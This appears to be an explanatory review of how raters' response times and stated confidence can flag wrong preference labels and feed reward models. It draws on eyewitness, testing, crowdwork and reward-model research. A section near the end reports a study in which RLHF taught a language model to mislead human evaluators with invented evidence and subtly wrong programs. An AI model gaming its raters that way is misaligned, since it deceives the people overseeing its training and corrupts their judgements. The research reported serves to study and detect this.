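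| Confidence | Time | Correct picks | Wrong picks | Accuracy by the formula | Accuracy counting all wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | under 5 s | 56 | 11 | 97% | 84% |
| 90–100 | 5–15 s | 66 | 11 | 97% | 86% |
| 90–100 | over 15 s | 6 | 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 0–80 | under 5 s | 46 | 15 | 95% | 75% |
| 0–80 | 5–15 s | 81 | 56 | 90% | 59% |
| 0–80 | over 15 s | 22 | 27 | 83% | 45% |

Slow picks were less accurate at both levels of confidence, and the trend was statistically significant at both when the researchers counted all the wrong picks. Only nine confident picks took more than 15 seconds, so the 67% figure is rough. The researchers saw no sign of a sudden drop in accuracy at 10 to 12 seconds.

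These counts also show how much confidence and response time add to each other, which the experiments with dots did not settle. Sorting the picks in the table by the two confidence levels gives an AUC of 0.63, sorting by the three time bands gives 0.62, and using all six combinations gives 0.68. Finer confidence levels would probably raise the AUC for confidence alone and shrink the gain from adding time. The combined signal would still rank a wrong pick above a right one about a third of the time.

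The earlier calculation with Calder-Travis and colleagues' formula showed that, at equal confidence, a slow answer can be more trustworthy than a fast one if the drift is constant. Among witnesses, slow picks were instead less trustworthy than fast ones made with equal confidence, probably because some witnesses remember the culprit's face much better than others do. But each witness made only one pick, so the data can't show whether the same person's slow picks are worse than their fast ones.

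Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, collected 36 to 40 decisions from each participant. In every round, they studied a face, did another task for a minute or two, and tried to identify the face in a lineup or a single photograph. The table gives the accuracy of suspect identifications in the worst and best of three bands of confidence or speed.

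| Experiment | By confidence | By response time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 61–95% | 78–93% |
| 1 | 64–96% | 78–91% |
| 2 | 66–93% | 74–86% |
| 3 | 69–93% | 76–79% |

Confidence separated right from wrong identifications better than speed did in all four. The bands aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers divided response times into roughly equal thirds but divided confidence at fixed points on its scale. However, confidence also did better in statistical models that used no bands and allowed for differences between people, in the pilot and the first two experiments. In both of those experiments, speed still helped separate right from wrong among confident identifications, but it helped among doubtful ones only in the second.

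Response time barely predicted accuracy when people decided that the face was absent. In the first experiment, accuracy for these decisions ranged only from 83% to 87% across the time bands. Brewer and colleagues likewise found no difference in speed between right and wrong rejections. Labelling forms sometimes let raters call a comparison a tie. A tie may resemble a rejection, because neither output has gathered much support, so developers should test any time-based flag separately on ties.

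### Estimating errors without knowing the answers

Seale-Carlisle and colleagues also analysed 141 lineups from real investigations by the Houston police, who had recorded response times in five-second steps. The researchers couldn't be sure which suspects were guilty, but they knew every filler pick was an error, so they used those picks to estimate how often witnesses picked the suspect by chance.

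Among witnesses with low or medium confidence who took more than 15 seconds, 8 picked the suspect and 28 picked a filler. A person guessing among six photographs is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect, so 28 filler picks imply about 5.6 suspect picks by chance. If half of the suspects are innocent, 2.8 of those picks fell on innocent people. That leaves 5.2 guilty suspects out of 8, or 65%, close to the researchers' estimate of 64%. Among highly confident witnesses who took less than 5 seconds, 26 picked the suspect and 2 picked a filler, and the estimate is 99%.

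Some of these groups are tiny, with only six witnesses of low or medium confidence answering within 5 seconds. The difference between fast and slow picks was statistically significant only for confident witnesses. Larger datasets support the general result. *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them*, a doctoral thesis, reanalysed more than 58,000 identifications from published studies and found that fast, highly confident ones were consistently more than 90% accurate. However, *Natural Appearance Change Dramatically Harms Eyewitness Identification Accuracy* (2026) reports that speed and confidence are both less useful as signals of accuracy when the culprit's appearance has changed since the crime.

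Developers could borrow the filler method by planting comparisons in which they already know the better output. In a lineup, the method works only if a guessing witness is as likely to pick the suspect as any one filler, so police choose fillers who match the witness's description. Similarly, the worse output in a planted comparison should be plausible. If it answers a different prompt, developers can use mistakes to identify raters who aren't reading, but will learn little about how often attentive raters misjudge two plausible answers.

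### Answers too fast to be real attempts

Test developers treat very fast answers as a warning that the student may have guessed. When a test doesn't affect their grades, some students click through questions without reading them. In *Response Time Effort* (2005), Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed detecting this with a minimum time for each question, based on its length: 3 seconds for fewer than 200 characters, 5 seconds for 200 to 1,000, and 10 seconds for more than 1,000. They classified any faster answer as a rapid guess.

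A student's response time effort is the share of questions on which she took at least the minimum time. If she answers 9 of 60 questions faster than that, it is 0.85. It measures how seriously she took the test. Her score alone can't show this, because a student who knows little and one who doesn't try can get the same number right.

Wise and Kong checked their classification against accuracy and found that rapid guesses were right about as often as random choices, while slower answers were right much more often. This supports a time cutoff more strongly than a difference in average speed would, because answers at chance accuracy contain no information about what the student knows. Fast guesses in the accumulation models are also at chance accuracy.

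Five seconds can be plenty for a witness, who may recognise a face at a glance, but far too little for a student who has to read at least some of a 1,000-character question before answering it. So a developer who wants to apply this method needs to know how little reading is enough for a sound choice. In 10 seconds, a rater could read only about 40 words, which might be enough to see that one output is in the wrong language but not to find a mistake in the last paragraph.

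The accuracy check is somewhat harder with preference labels because a random choice between two outputs is right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for four answers, which leaves a smaller gap between guessing and careful work. If careful raters are right 75% of the time, 40 very fast labels on comparisons with known answers would still be enough for a first test. If all 40 were guesses, their accuracy would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it would usually be distinguishable from that of careful raters.

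### Slow answers in reading and problem solving

Once people make a real attempt, taking longer can be associated with either success or failure. Frank Goldhammer and colleagues found both in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated by task difficulty and skill* (2014), which analysed data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German field test of an international survey of adult skills. Participants did reading and problem-solving tasks on a computer. People who spent longer on a task were less likely to succeed in reading but more likely to succeed in problem solving.

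Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work is routine. Practised readers recognise words and follow sentences with little effort, so a long time suggests that something has gone wrong. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires planning, trying a step and checking the result, and a person who finishes early has probably skipped some of this. Two other results fit this explanation. In problem solving, taking more time helped more on harder tasks and helped less for more skilled people, who can do more of the work by routine. In reading, slowness was most strongly linked to failure on the easiest tasks.

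Participants decided how long to spend, so these results don't prove that extra time caused success. Someone who sees a promising approach to a problem may keep working because she expects to solve it. For flagging wrong labels, the cause matters less than whether the association holds, but a developer who wants to improve labels by making raters wait would need an experiment to test whether waiting helps.

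Comparing AI outputs can involve either kind of work. For a fluent reader, judging which of two apologies sounds kinder is mostly routine. Checking which of two programs handles an empty file correctly takes several deliberate steps, and a rater who chooses after 15 seconds probably didn't trace the code.

Mixing the two kinds of comparison can hide both effects. Suppose fast labels are 90% right and slow ones 70% right when raters judge tone, but fast labels are 60% right and slow ones 80% right when they judge code. If all four groups of labels are the same size, fast and slow labels will both be 75% right overall. A developer looking only at the combined labels would conclude that response time is useless, even though it predicts accuracy within each kind of comparison.

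### Time, deadlines and confidence in causal reasoning

Confidence might help tell whether a long response time reflects useful work or difficulty. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, studied this with questions about causes and effects. Participants learned, for example, that low interest rates and high trade deficits can each cause low retirement savings. They studied sample cases showing how strong the links were, then estimated probabilities from 0% to 100%. Each person answered 243 questions, a third each under deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. The researchers measured error as the distance in percentage points from the answer that probability theory gives.

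In the first experiment, the average error fell from 14.5 points with a 6-second deadline to 13.8 with 9 seconds and 12.6 with 20 seconds. But within each deadline, people's slower answers were worse. For each standard deviation of extra response time, the error grew by about 16% with the 6-second deadline, 7% with 9 seconds and 3% with 20 seconds. So a developer who gave raters more time could get better labels and still find that the slowest labels were the worst.

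In the second experiment, participants also reported their confidence after each answer. Confident answers had smaller errors (coefficient −6.14, standard error 1.25). Longer response times went with larger errors when confidence was low and with smaller errors when it was high (interaction −2.62, standard error 1.16, p = 0.023). Kolvoort and colleagues suggest that people sometimes take a long time because they are deliberating well and sometimes because the question is too hard for them, and that their confidence reflects which is the case.

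If this held for preference labels, a developer should review slow labels when the labeler was doubtful but keep them when the labeler was confident. The evidence for such a rule is thin. The researchers excluded 20 of the 37 participants because their average error was above 18 points, the error they would have made by answering 50% every time. The result therefore describes only the 17 people who did no worse than that, and the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −4.9 to −0.3. The scale of the coefficients is also unclear, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

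Eyewitnesses showed no such reversal, since even their confident picks tended to be less accurate when slow. This may be because deliberation can improve an estimate of probability but can't restore a memory of a face, though neither study tested that explanation. If so, a rater checking a calculation would resemble Kolvoort and colleagues' participants, and a rater relying on her first impression would be more like a witness.

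Some errors in causal reasoning were almost unrelated to time or confidence. Suppose a friend has a headache, which could come only from alcohol or flu. Learning that he drank last night should make flu less likely, because alcohol already explains the headache. On such questions in the first experiment, participants should have lowered their estimate of one cause's probability by 11.4 percentage points when they learned that the other cause was present, but they raised it by 4.9 points on average. The deadline had no detectable effect on this mistake in either experiment, and confidence had no detectable relationship with it in the second, so people who share a faulty way of reasoning can apply it without hesitation or doubt.

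### Why misleading questions produce fast, confident errors

As described earlier, people tend to be more confident in popular answers, so confidence misleads where the majority is wrong. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat found that people also give popular answers faster. On general-knowledge questions that most people get wrong, people therefore gave wrong answers faster and with more confidence than right ones.

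In Koriat's explanation, people who don't simply remember the answer call to mind a few considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches, and pick the answer that most of these favour. Their confidence depends on how consistently the considerations agree. People with similar experience draw on much the same stock of considerations, so if most of the stock favours one answer, most people will choose it, and those who do will usually find that their considerations agree.

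Suppose a person is asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sydney is larger and more famous, so assume each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring it and a 30% chance of favouring Canberra. The person stops as soon as three considerations favour the same city, as in the race between two totals described earlier.

| | Sydney (wrong) | Canberra (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people choosing it | 84% | 16% |
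| Considerations needed, on average | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Considerations that favour the choice, on average | 82% | 72% |
| Choices with unanimous considerations (3–0) | 41% | 17% |
| Choices with a narrow majority (3–2) | 22% | 49% |

People give the wrong answer more often, faster and with more confidence on this question. A flag that marked the 3–2 choices, which are made most slowly and with the least confidence, would select 49% of the correct answers and only 22% of the wrong ones. Confidence has an AUC of 0.33 here, so the flag would work better reversed, but a person would need to know already that the question was misleading to know to reverse it.

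A developer could easily miss the problem in pooled data. Suppose only one question in five is misleading, and in the other four each consideration has a 70% chance of favouring the correct answer. Unanimous choices are correct 76% of the time and 3–2 choices 62% of the time, so low confidence looks like a reasonable warning sign. But the misleading questions produce 56% of all errors. Reviewing every 3–2 choice would mean checking 26% of the answers to find 34% of the errors, only slightly more than the 26% expected from checking the same number at random.

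Collecting more answers from similar people doesn't solve this problem, since a majority vote on the example question would almost always choose Sydney. Solving it requires different considerations, for example from a specialist or from a reference work that the rater has to consult. An AI output may also mislead raters if it contains a persuasive argument for a false claim.

The same theory is more encouraging if a wrong label is one that departs from the rater's own considered view. In *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (2011), Koriat showed people the same items several times. They were faster and more confident when they gave their most frequent answer. If a rater's usual choice represents her considered view, she is more likely to reverse a label that she gave slowly and with doubt. However, Koriat's tasks involved comparing simple visual features, such as the lengths of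 lines. Brus and colleagues' results on value-based choice suggest that some of the instability in people's preferences is not reflected in their confidence.

### Consulting the outputs again

A witness can't go back to the crime to check her memory, and Koriat's participants had to answer from what they already knew. But a rater usually has both outputs in front of her, and she can reread a paragraph, work through a calculation or look up the capital of Australia. Extra time can therefore give her evidence she didn't have at the start, which may overturn a confident first impression.

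Response time alone doesn't show whether a rater checked a fact. A rater who spends 60 seconds hesitating between two answers has the same response time as one who spends 60 seconds confirming a fact, although the second rater's label deserves much more trust as a factual judgement. A labelling platform could distinguish them by recording whether a rater opened a source or reread the disputed passage. For tasks with checkable answers, that record might be a better guide to whether the label is correct than either the total time or the rater's confidence.

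## What raters' times and stated confidence reveal in labelling work

Labelling platforms can log clicks, scrolling and pauses as well as response times, and they can ask raters how sure they are. Researchers have compared these records with several measures of work quality, mostly in simpler tasks than choosing between two AI outputs. The records predict poor work, but largely because some raters are less reliable and some items are hard for everyone, and they are much less useful for identifying which individual labels are wrong.

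### Clicks, scrolling and pauses

Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, logged what people did in the browser while working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They then trained models to predict the quality of each submission from the log alone.

| Task | Standard for good work | Submissions | Correlation of predicted and actual quality |
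|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns in a list of 40 words | Known parts of speech | 185 | 0.33 |
| Write tags for four images | Ratings by two judges | 114 | 0.59 |
| Read a passage and answer nine questions | Correct answers | 63 | 0.26 |

Predictions from the logs were least accurate for the reading task, which is the most similar to preference labelling. The predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with the scores, so they accounted for about 7% of the variation.

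Only 21 people produced the 185 noun submissions, about nine each. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur added each worker's identity to the model's inputs, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.89, which means the share of variation explained rose from 11% to 80%. Identity can help only if the model was trained on other work by the same person, so the improvement came from distinguishing good raters from bad ones. A developer could get much of this information by giving each rater a few comparisons with known answers.

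Some of the other results look better than they are. In the image task, the two judges agreed that 17 of the 114 submissions were cheating. A simple rule based on total time and the number of different characters typed classified 93% of the submissions correctly, but calling every submission honest would have been right for 85% of them. The work was also unusually varied because the researchers had asked about half of the participants to do as little as they could without getting caught.

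Even so, the logs were useful for more than detecting cheating, since predicted and actual quality had a correlation of 0.46 among the 81 submissions that the judges found acceptable. But each score covered a whole submission, so even a perfect prediction would not have shown which of 40 words a person had misclassified.

The logs also showed that the times platforms report can be inaccurate. People spent an average of 73 seconds on a noun list, and Mechanical Turk's own figure was off by an average of 21 seconds. Workers often accept several tasks and leave some open while they finish others, so a developer who wants to use response time has to measure how long a rater is active on the page.

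### Using speed to weight labels

Raters' speed and workload can also serve as weights when developers train a model. Ng, Jaidka and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Behavior Prediction*, tried this with messages from the strategy game Diplomacy. Mechanical Turk raters had marked four features of each sentence, such as whether it tried to build rapport. The researchers trained models to predict these features and multiplied the predictions by a weight based on, for instance, the raters' average time per task, how many tasks they had completed or how often they agreed. A final model used the weighted predictions to estimate whether the recipient had thought the message was a lie.

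The best weighted versions scored 14% higher on average than the unweighted ones. But they were scored against the player's suspicion, so the experiment did not test whether the raters' labels were right. Ng and colleagues also picked the best of several weights for each kind of model, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

The evidence for speed itself is weaker still. In the type of model that gained most, weighting by work time raised the score from 0.380 to 0.487, while weighting by agreement raised it to 0.553. About a dozen combinations of model and weight scored 0.487, including several models without any weights. The score averages performance on suspected and unsuspected messages, so a model that called every message unsuspected would score 0.487 if about 95% of the messages were unsuspected. Some of the apparent gain from work time may therefore come from models that rarely or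 never called a message suspected.

Work time also had almost no correlation with agreement between raters (0.04). Agreement was lower on sentences whose raters had completed many tasks (−0.44), but that correlation concerns the raters' workload, not the speed of any one label. The sentences averaged only 16.5 words, yet the recorded times averaged 297 seconds and reached 10,477 seconds (nearly three hours), so many of them probably include time when the rater was doing something else.

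### Raters, images and hours at work

To find out whether wrong labels come from raters or from items, researchers need many raters to label the same items. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) uses such data from a professional labelling platform. In the larger of its two datasets, 94 raters gave more than a million answers to questions about small sections of street photographs, such as "Is the object in the crop a human being?", and took 0.9 seconds per answer on average. The majority vote was the standard, and 4.2% of answers differed from it, including "can't solve" answers.

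Liao and colleagues used the question, the day, the rater, the image and how many hours the rater had worked without a long break to predict these departures. The table shows how well each combination of these factors explained them. A value of 0 means the model did no better than assuming the same risk for every answer.

| Information in the model | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
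| Day, and question where it varied | 0.091 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus hours at work | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| The same, plus hours and rater | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| The same, plus hours and image | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| All of these | 0.220 | 0.319 |

Hours at work added very little once the model included the question and the day, raising the AUC for predicting a departure by 0.009 in the larger dataset. Adding the rater raised it by a further 0.072, while adding the image instead raised it by 0.138. With everything included, the AUC was 0.918. These values are somewhat inflated because Liao and colleagues measured them on the same answers they used to estimate each rater's and each image's tendency to produce disagreement.

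The larger dataset showed a pattern of tiredness. In the fitted model, the odds of disagreeing with the majority fell to a low of 39% below their starting value after about 1.6 hours of work, then returned to that value after about 3.2 hours. In the smaller dataset, with 18 raters, the pattern disappeared once the model accounted for differences between raters and images. Discounting labels from late in a shift would therefore have helped little in the larger dataset and not at all in the smaller one.

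The model did not include how long a rater spent on each answer, so it is unclear whether unusually slow or fast answers would have improved its predictions. A developer who already has several labels per item and a history for each rater can predict disagreement well without timing anyone, so response time would have to improve on those predictions to be useful.

Liao and colleagues also simulated a platform that cancels a planned label if it will probably disagree with the majority. The platform could have skipped more than 35% of the labels in the larger dataset while keeping over 99.9% of the majority decisions. This is sensible when raters are judging whether an object is a person. With preference labels, the same method would leave minority tastes unrecorded and preserve the majority's factual mistakes.

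### Quick and careful labelling

*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022) tested experimentally what happens when the same kind of rater takes more time, which records of ordinary work can't show. Twelve people labelled images as quickly as possible, with a timer that urged them to answer within 5 seconds. Another twelve labelled the same images as carefully as possible, with no time limit and for 1.5 times the pay. Each person sorted 300 images into categories, and the labels in the published dataset counted as correct.

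| Images | Accuracy, quick | Accuracy, careful | Seconds per image, quick | Seconds per image, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 97.6% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Clothing | 72.1% | 76.8% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Handwritten Japanese letters | 58.1% | 60.1% | 3.4 | 6.1 |

The table shows that raters are slower and less accurate on harder images. Within the clothing row, however, the slower group is more accurate. Accumulation models predict both patterns. A developer who knew only that one label took 4 seconds and another took 3 could not tell which pattern explained the difference.

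Taking more care prevented the most errors per extra second on images of moderate difficulty. The careful group needed about 24 extra seconds for each error it avoided on clothing and 138 on the letters, where the difference in accuracy could easily have arisen by chance. But with only 12 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real benefit on hard images. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points for the letters and from 0 to +9 for clothing.

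In the clothing task, the relation between time and accuracy changed during the session. On the first 50 images, careful raters spent 4.9 seconds per image and quick raters 3.1, but their accuracy was almost equal (73.7% and 73.2%). On the last 50, the careful group had sped up to 3.5 seconds and was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the quick group at 3.0 seconds. Chang and colleagues say the reason for the change is unclear. Perhaps the careful raters used the early images to learn how to tell a pullover from a T-shirt. The careful group's less accurate labels were in its slower half, so a rule that flagged the faster half for review, on the belief that haste causes errors, would have selected the better labels.

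Models trained on more accurate labels were also more accurate. Simple image classifiers trained on the careful clothing labels were 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points more accurate on new images than those trained on the quick labels. For digits and letters, where careful and quick labels were similarly accurate, the classifiers hardly differed in accuracy.

### Does confidence improve a vote?

After the task, Chang and colleagues asked the raters how confident they had felt about each kind of image. Whichever style they had used, most felt confident about the digits and none about the letters, so their confidence followed the difficulty of the images. A single confidence rating for 100 images can't show whether a rater knew which of her labels were wrong. A platform would have to ask for confidence with each label to find that out.

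If a platform does this, it can give confident raters more weight in a vote. When raters make independent errors, the best weight for a rater whose chance of being right is p is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of comparison and two others are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first rater's choice always decides the vote. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain majority vote.

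This advantage depends on calibration. If the rater who claims 90% confidence is right only 60% of the time, giving her the deciding vote produces 60% accuracy, compared with 65% for a plain majority. Weighting helps here only if she is right more than 69% of the time when she claims to be 90% sure. Developers can't assume this of raters who use a confidence scale in their own way, so they would need to compare raters' labels with known answers to set the weights.

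Weighting helps much less if the raters are equally good and only their momentary evidence differs. In the earlier race to three considerations, where each has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, the best weights for choices made at 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2 are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. With three raters, the weighted vote is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a plain majority. Most of the 11-point gain in the previous example came from identifying the better rater, which is also possible from a record of her past accuracy.

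Weighting votes by confidence also can't correct the result on a misleading question, such as the one about Australia's capital, because Koriat found that people give wrong answers to such questions with more confidence than right ones.

Voting also works only if the labels contain some information. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a text was consistent with its source. Three workers judged each of 400 examples, and they agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority votes were close to random when compared with labels that experts had checked. The researchers had deliberately recruited workers without special training, so trained raters could do much better.

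### Confidence from outside the rater

Nahum and colleagues found labelling errors using the confidence of language models rather than of raters. They had four models, including GPT-4, judge 160 examples from each of four published datasets, with several versions of the instructions. They measured confidence as the average probability that the models gave to an answer. Where the models' answer contradicted the published label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answer, then discussed their disagreements.

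The published labels were wrong in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Contradiction by the models was a useful flag even without high confidence, as the experts found errors in 28% to 62% of the contradicted labels across the datasets. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong.

The experts did not check labels that the models agreed with, so the standard counted any mistake shared by the original raters and the models as correct. At first, the experts agreed with each other on only 76% of the examples they both judged. Agreement rose to 93% after discussion.

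Nahum and colleagues then removed or reversed the contradicted labels in separate training data. With a high enough confidence threshold, both changes significantly improved the trained model, and reversing labels worked better than removing them. Removing or reversing randomly chosen labels did not help. A flag can therefore improve a model if it is precise enough, but this result concerns factual judgements. A language model's confident disagreement with a rater about which of two poems is better does not show that the rater made a mistake.

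### Raters who contradict themselves

Checking whether raters are consistent requires neither an expert nor a majority, because each rater's judgement is compared with their own judgement on another occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. The researchers looked for pairs of requests with similar meanings and compared the scores each person gave them.

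In three of the pairs, the two requests differed only in wording. The same person's scores for the two requests differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a more technical description of the same sabotage.

Raters with above-average inconsistency also tended to see less harm, giving scores 13.2 points lower on average than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

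Removing inconsistent raters can change the majority label even if nobody changes a score. Suppose five raters give a request scores of 90, 80, 45, 40 and 40, and a score above 50 counts as harmful. The majority considers the request harmless. If the developer removes the rater who gave 45 and one who gave 40 because they are inconsistent elsewhere, two of the remaining three raters consider it harmful.

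The analysis does not show that the original 18.6% of verdicts were wrong. A person who gives 100 to every alarming request is consistent, and scores close to the top of a scale have little room to vary, so selecting consistent raters may also select strict ones. The researchers found the bias in harm scores and the changed verdicts, but had no independent standard for which verdicts were right. They also say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting such raters improves reward models.

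The inconsistency measure uses only the scores, so it can't show whether people were quick or doubtful when they contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics predicted inconsistency, and found that they explained little or nothing. Inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks. Screening raters in advance is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

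Ghafouri and colleagues propose further checks, such as repeating a small share of items in later sessions, rewording items and changing the order in which raters see them. They suggest excluding or down-weighting responses that show no underlying preference, while keeping stable disagreements. A platform that also recorded response times and confidence for repeated items could test whether raters more often reverse labels they gave slowly or with doubt.

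### When the output misleads the rater

Repetition and careful reading offer less protection when an AI output is persuasive and wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements to train a language model, made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. It also raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

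The model learned to deceive without anyone instructing it to. If raters approve of answers that look well supported, training rewards whatever makes answers look that way, including both correct evidence and invented evidence that raters have no time to check. Similarly, a program can contain a mistake and still pass the few tests an evaluator thinks to run.

Accumulation models show why raters can make quick, confident errors when a wrong answer is convincing. Suppose a rater's decision boundary is 1 and she finds a wrong answer slightly more appealing than a correct one, giving a drift of 0.5 towards the wrong answer. She chooses it 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units on average. If training makes the wrong answer more convincing and the drift rises to 2, she chooses it 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units on average. Her confidence also rises if it depends on her speed or on the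 balance of evidence.

In this calculation, her response times for the misleading answer have exactly the same distribution as her response times for an obviously better correct answer, because only the direction of the drift differs. A flag based on time alone could not distinguish the two. Confidence could even mislead, because in a race between considerations, a rater who resists the persuasive answer chooses by a narrower margin on average and so would feel less sure of her correct choice.

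A long response time does not necessarily help either, because an evaluator who spends all of her 10 minutes reading a false argument may end up more convinced by it. To measure how often this happens, a platform could include persuasive wrong outputs among its planted comparisons and record raters' times, confidence and any checks they make.

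## Reward models trained with response times

A preference label shows which option someone preferred, but not how strongly. Because faster choices often reflect stronger preferences, several research groups have used response times as a measure of strength when training reward models. This works well with simulated times, but when Kaufmann and colleagues used times recorded during real comparisons of AI outputs, they were no more useful than random numbers.

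### From choices and times to a reward gap

The methods start from the basic diffusion model and treat the drift as the difference in reward between the two outputs, r. Suppose the boundary is 1 and the evidence total starts at 0. The total grows by r per unit of time on average, since the noise averages out, so at the moment of choice it averages r times the average decision time. But at that moment the total is always +1 (if the rater chooses A) or −1 (if she chooses B). Counting A as +1 and B as −1, the average choice therefore equals r times the average time, which gives:

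reward gap = E[choice] / E[time]

E is the average over many judgements of the same comparison. Sawarni and colleagues derive the same identity by dividing the diffusion model's formula for the average choice by its formula for the average time.

For example, suppose 100 raters with identical preferences compare a clear explanation with a muddled one. If 88 choose the clear one, the average choice is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If they take 0.76 units of time on average, the reward gap is 0.76 / 0.76 = 1. If 98 choose the better output in another pair and take 0.48 units on average, the average choice is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 and the reward gap is 0.96 / 0.48 = 2.

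The identity holds only for averages. Applying it to a single choice made after 0.25 time units would give a gap of 4, even though about 13% of choices are at least that fast when the true gap is 1.

Response times are most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. The last column of the table compares how many labels are needed with and without response times to estimate a gap with the same precision. Its values follow from Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for large samples, assuming that every comparison has the same gap.

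| Reward gap | Raters choosing the better output | Average time | Labels needed without times, relative to with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 times as many |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 times as many |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 times as many |

When the gap grows from 2 to 3, raters choose the better output less than two percentage points more often, so the two gaps are hard to distinguish from choices alone. The average response time falls by almost a third. But raters seldom choose the worse output at these gaps, so response times add the most information about preference strength where there are the fewest errors to find.

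### Learning from comparisons that raters see once

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to machine learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In a bandit problem, a program learns by choosing what to try next, in this case which pair of options to show a person. According to Sawarni and colleagues, the method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its guarantee applies as the number of answers to the same question grows. But developers usually train a neural network as the reward model, using a fixed set of comparisons with only a few labels each.

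Sawarni and colleagues adapted the approach to this situation. If a comparison has only one label, nobody can observe its average time, so a second model has to predict it from similar comparisons. The obvious way to train the reward model is then to minimise

(Y − r × t)²

where Y is the recorded choice (+1 or −1), r is the gap to be learned and t is the predicted average time. Any error in t passes straight into r. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true average time is 0.76, but the model predicts 0.91, which is 20% too high. The estimated gap is then 0.76 / 0.91 = 0.83.

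Their solution is to estimate the gap roughly from the choices alone and use this first estimate, q, to correct the loss:

(Y − (T − t) × q − r × t)²

T is the time the rater took. If the model predicts times that are too long, T − t is negative on average, and the extra term raises the estimate of r. With q = 0.8 in the example, the estimate becomes 0.97 instead of 0.83. The remaining error is the product of the errors in the two preliminary estimates (20% of the gap and about 17% from the time), so it stays small even when both are somewhat wrong.

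This protection covers errors in the predicted average. The example suggests that it does not cover errors in the allowance for non-decision time, such as reading, although Sawarni and colleagues say that it covers small ones. Suppose 0.19 units of reading time remain in every recorded time, and the model learns to predict times from those records. Both T and t are then 0.19 too high, so T − t averages zero and does not correct the error. The estimated gap is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80, whatever the value of q.

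The method also assumes that all raters share one reward function and one boundary, though a developer doesn't have to know the boundary's value. If the value is unknown, the method recovers the reward gap divided by the boundary, which still ranks outputs correctly.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method only on simulated choices and times. One experiment used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated pictures. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and a diffusion process generated the choices and times. The error-tolerant loss gave the most accurate rewards. In another experiment, with 2,000 artificial comparisons and an unknown boundary, the same loss reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at a boundary of 0.5 and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a boundary of 2.5.

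The improvement was smaller when measured by the reward lost from picking the wrong option. The lost reward fell from 0.298 to 0.254 at the lower boundary and from 0.376 to 0.309 at the higher one. The simpler loss function did almost as well, at 0.254 and 0.317. Since the simulated raters followed the diffusion model exactly, these results show what a developer could gain if real raters did too.

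### Averaging over raters who disagree

If raters want different things, the simple ratio of average choice to average time can favor the wrong output. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 30% prefer B by 2. The average gap is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, so B is better on average. But with a boundary of 1, about 52% of the choices go to A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices would put A slightly ahead, and so would the ratio, which gives a gap of +0.04.

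The times do contain the missing information. People who choose B take 0.65 units on average and people who choose A take 0.92, because most of the choices for B come from raters with a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use this by giving each choice a weight that depends on its time. They prove that only one smooth weighting function recovers the average gap for every possible mixture of raters. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

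| Time taken | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

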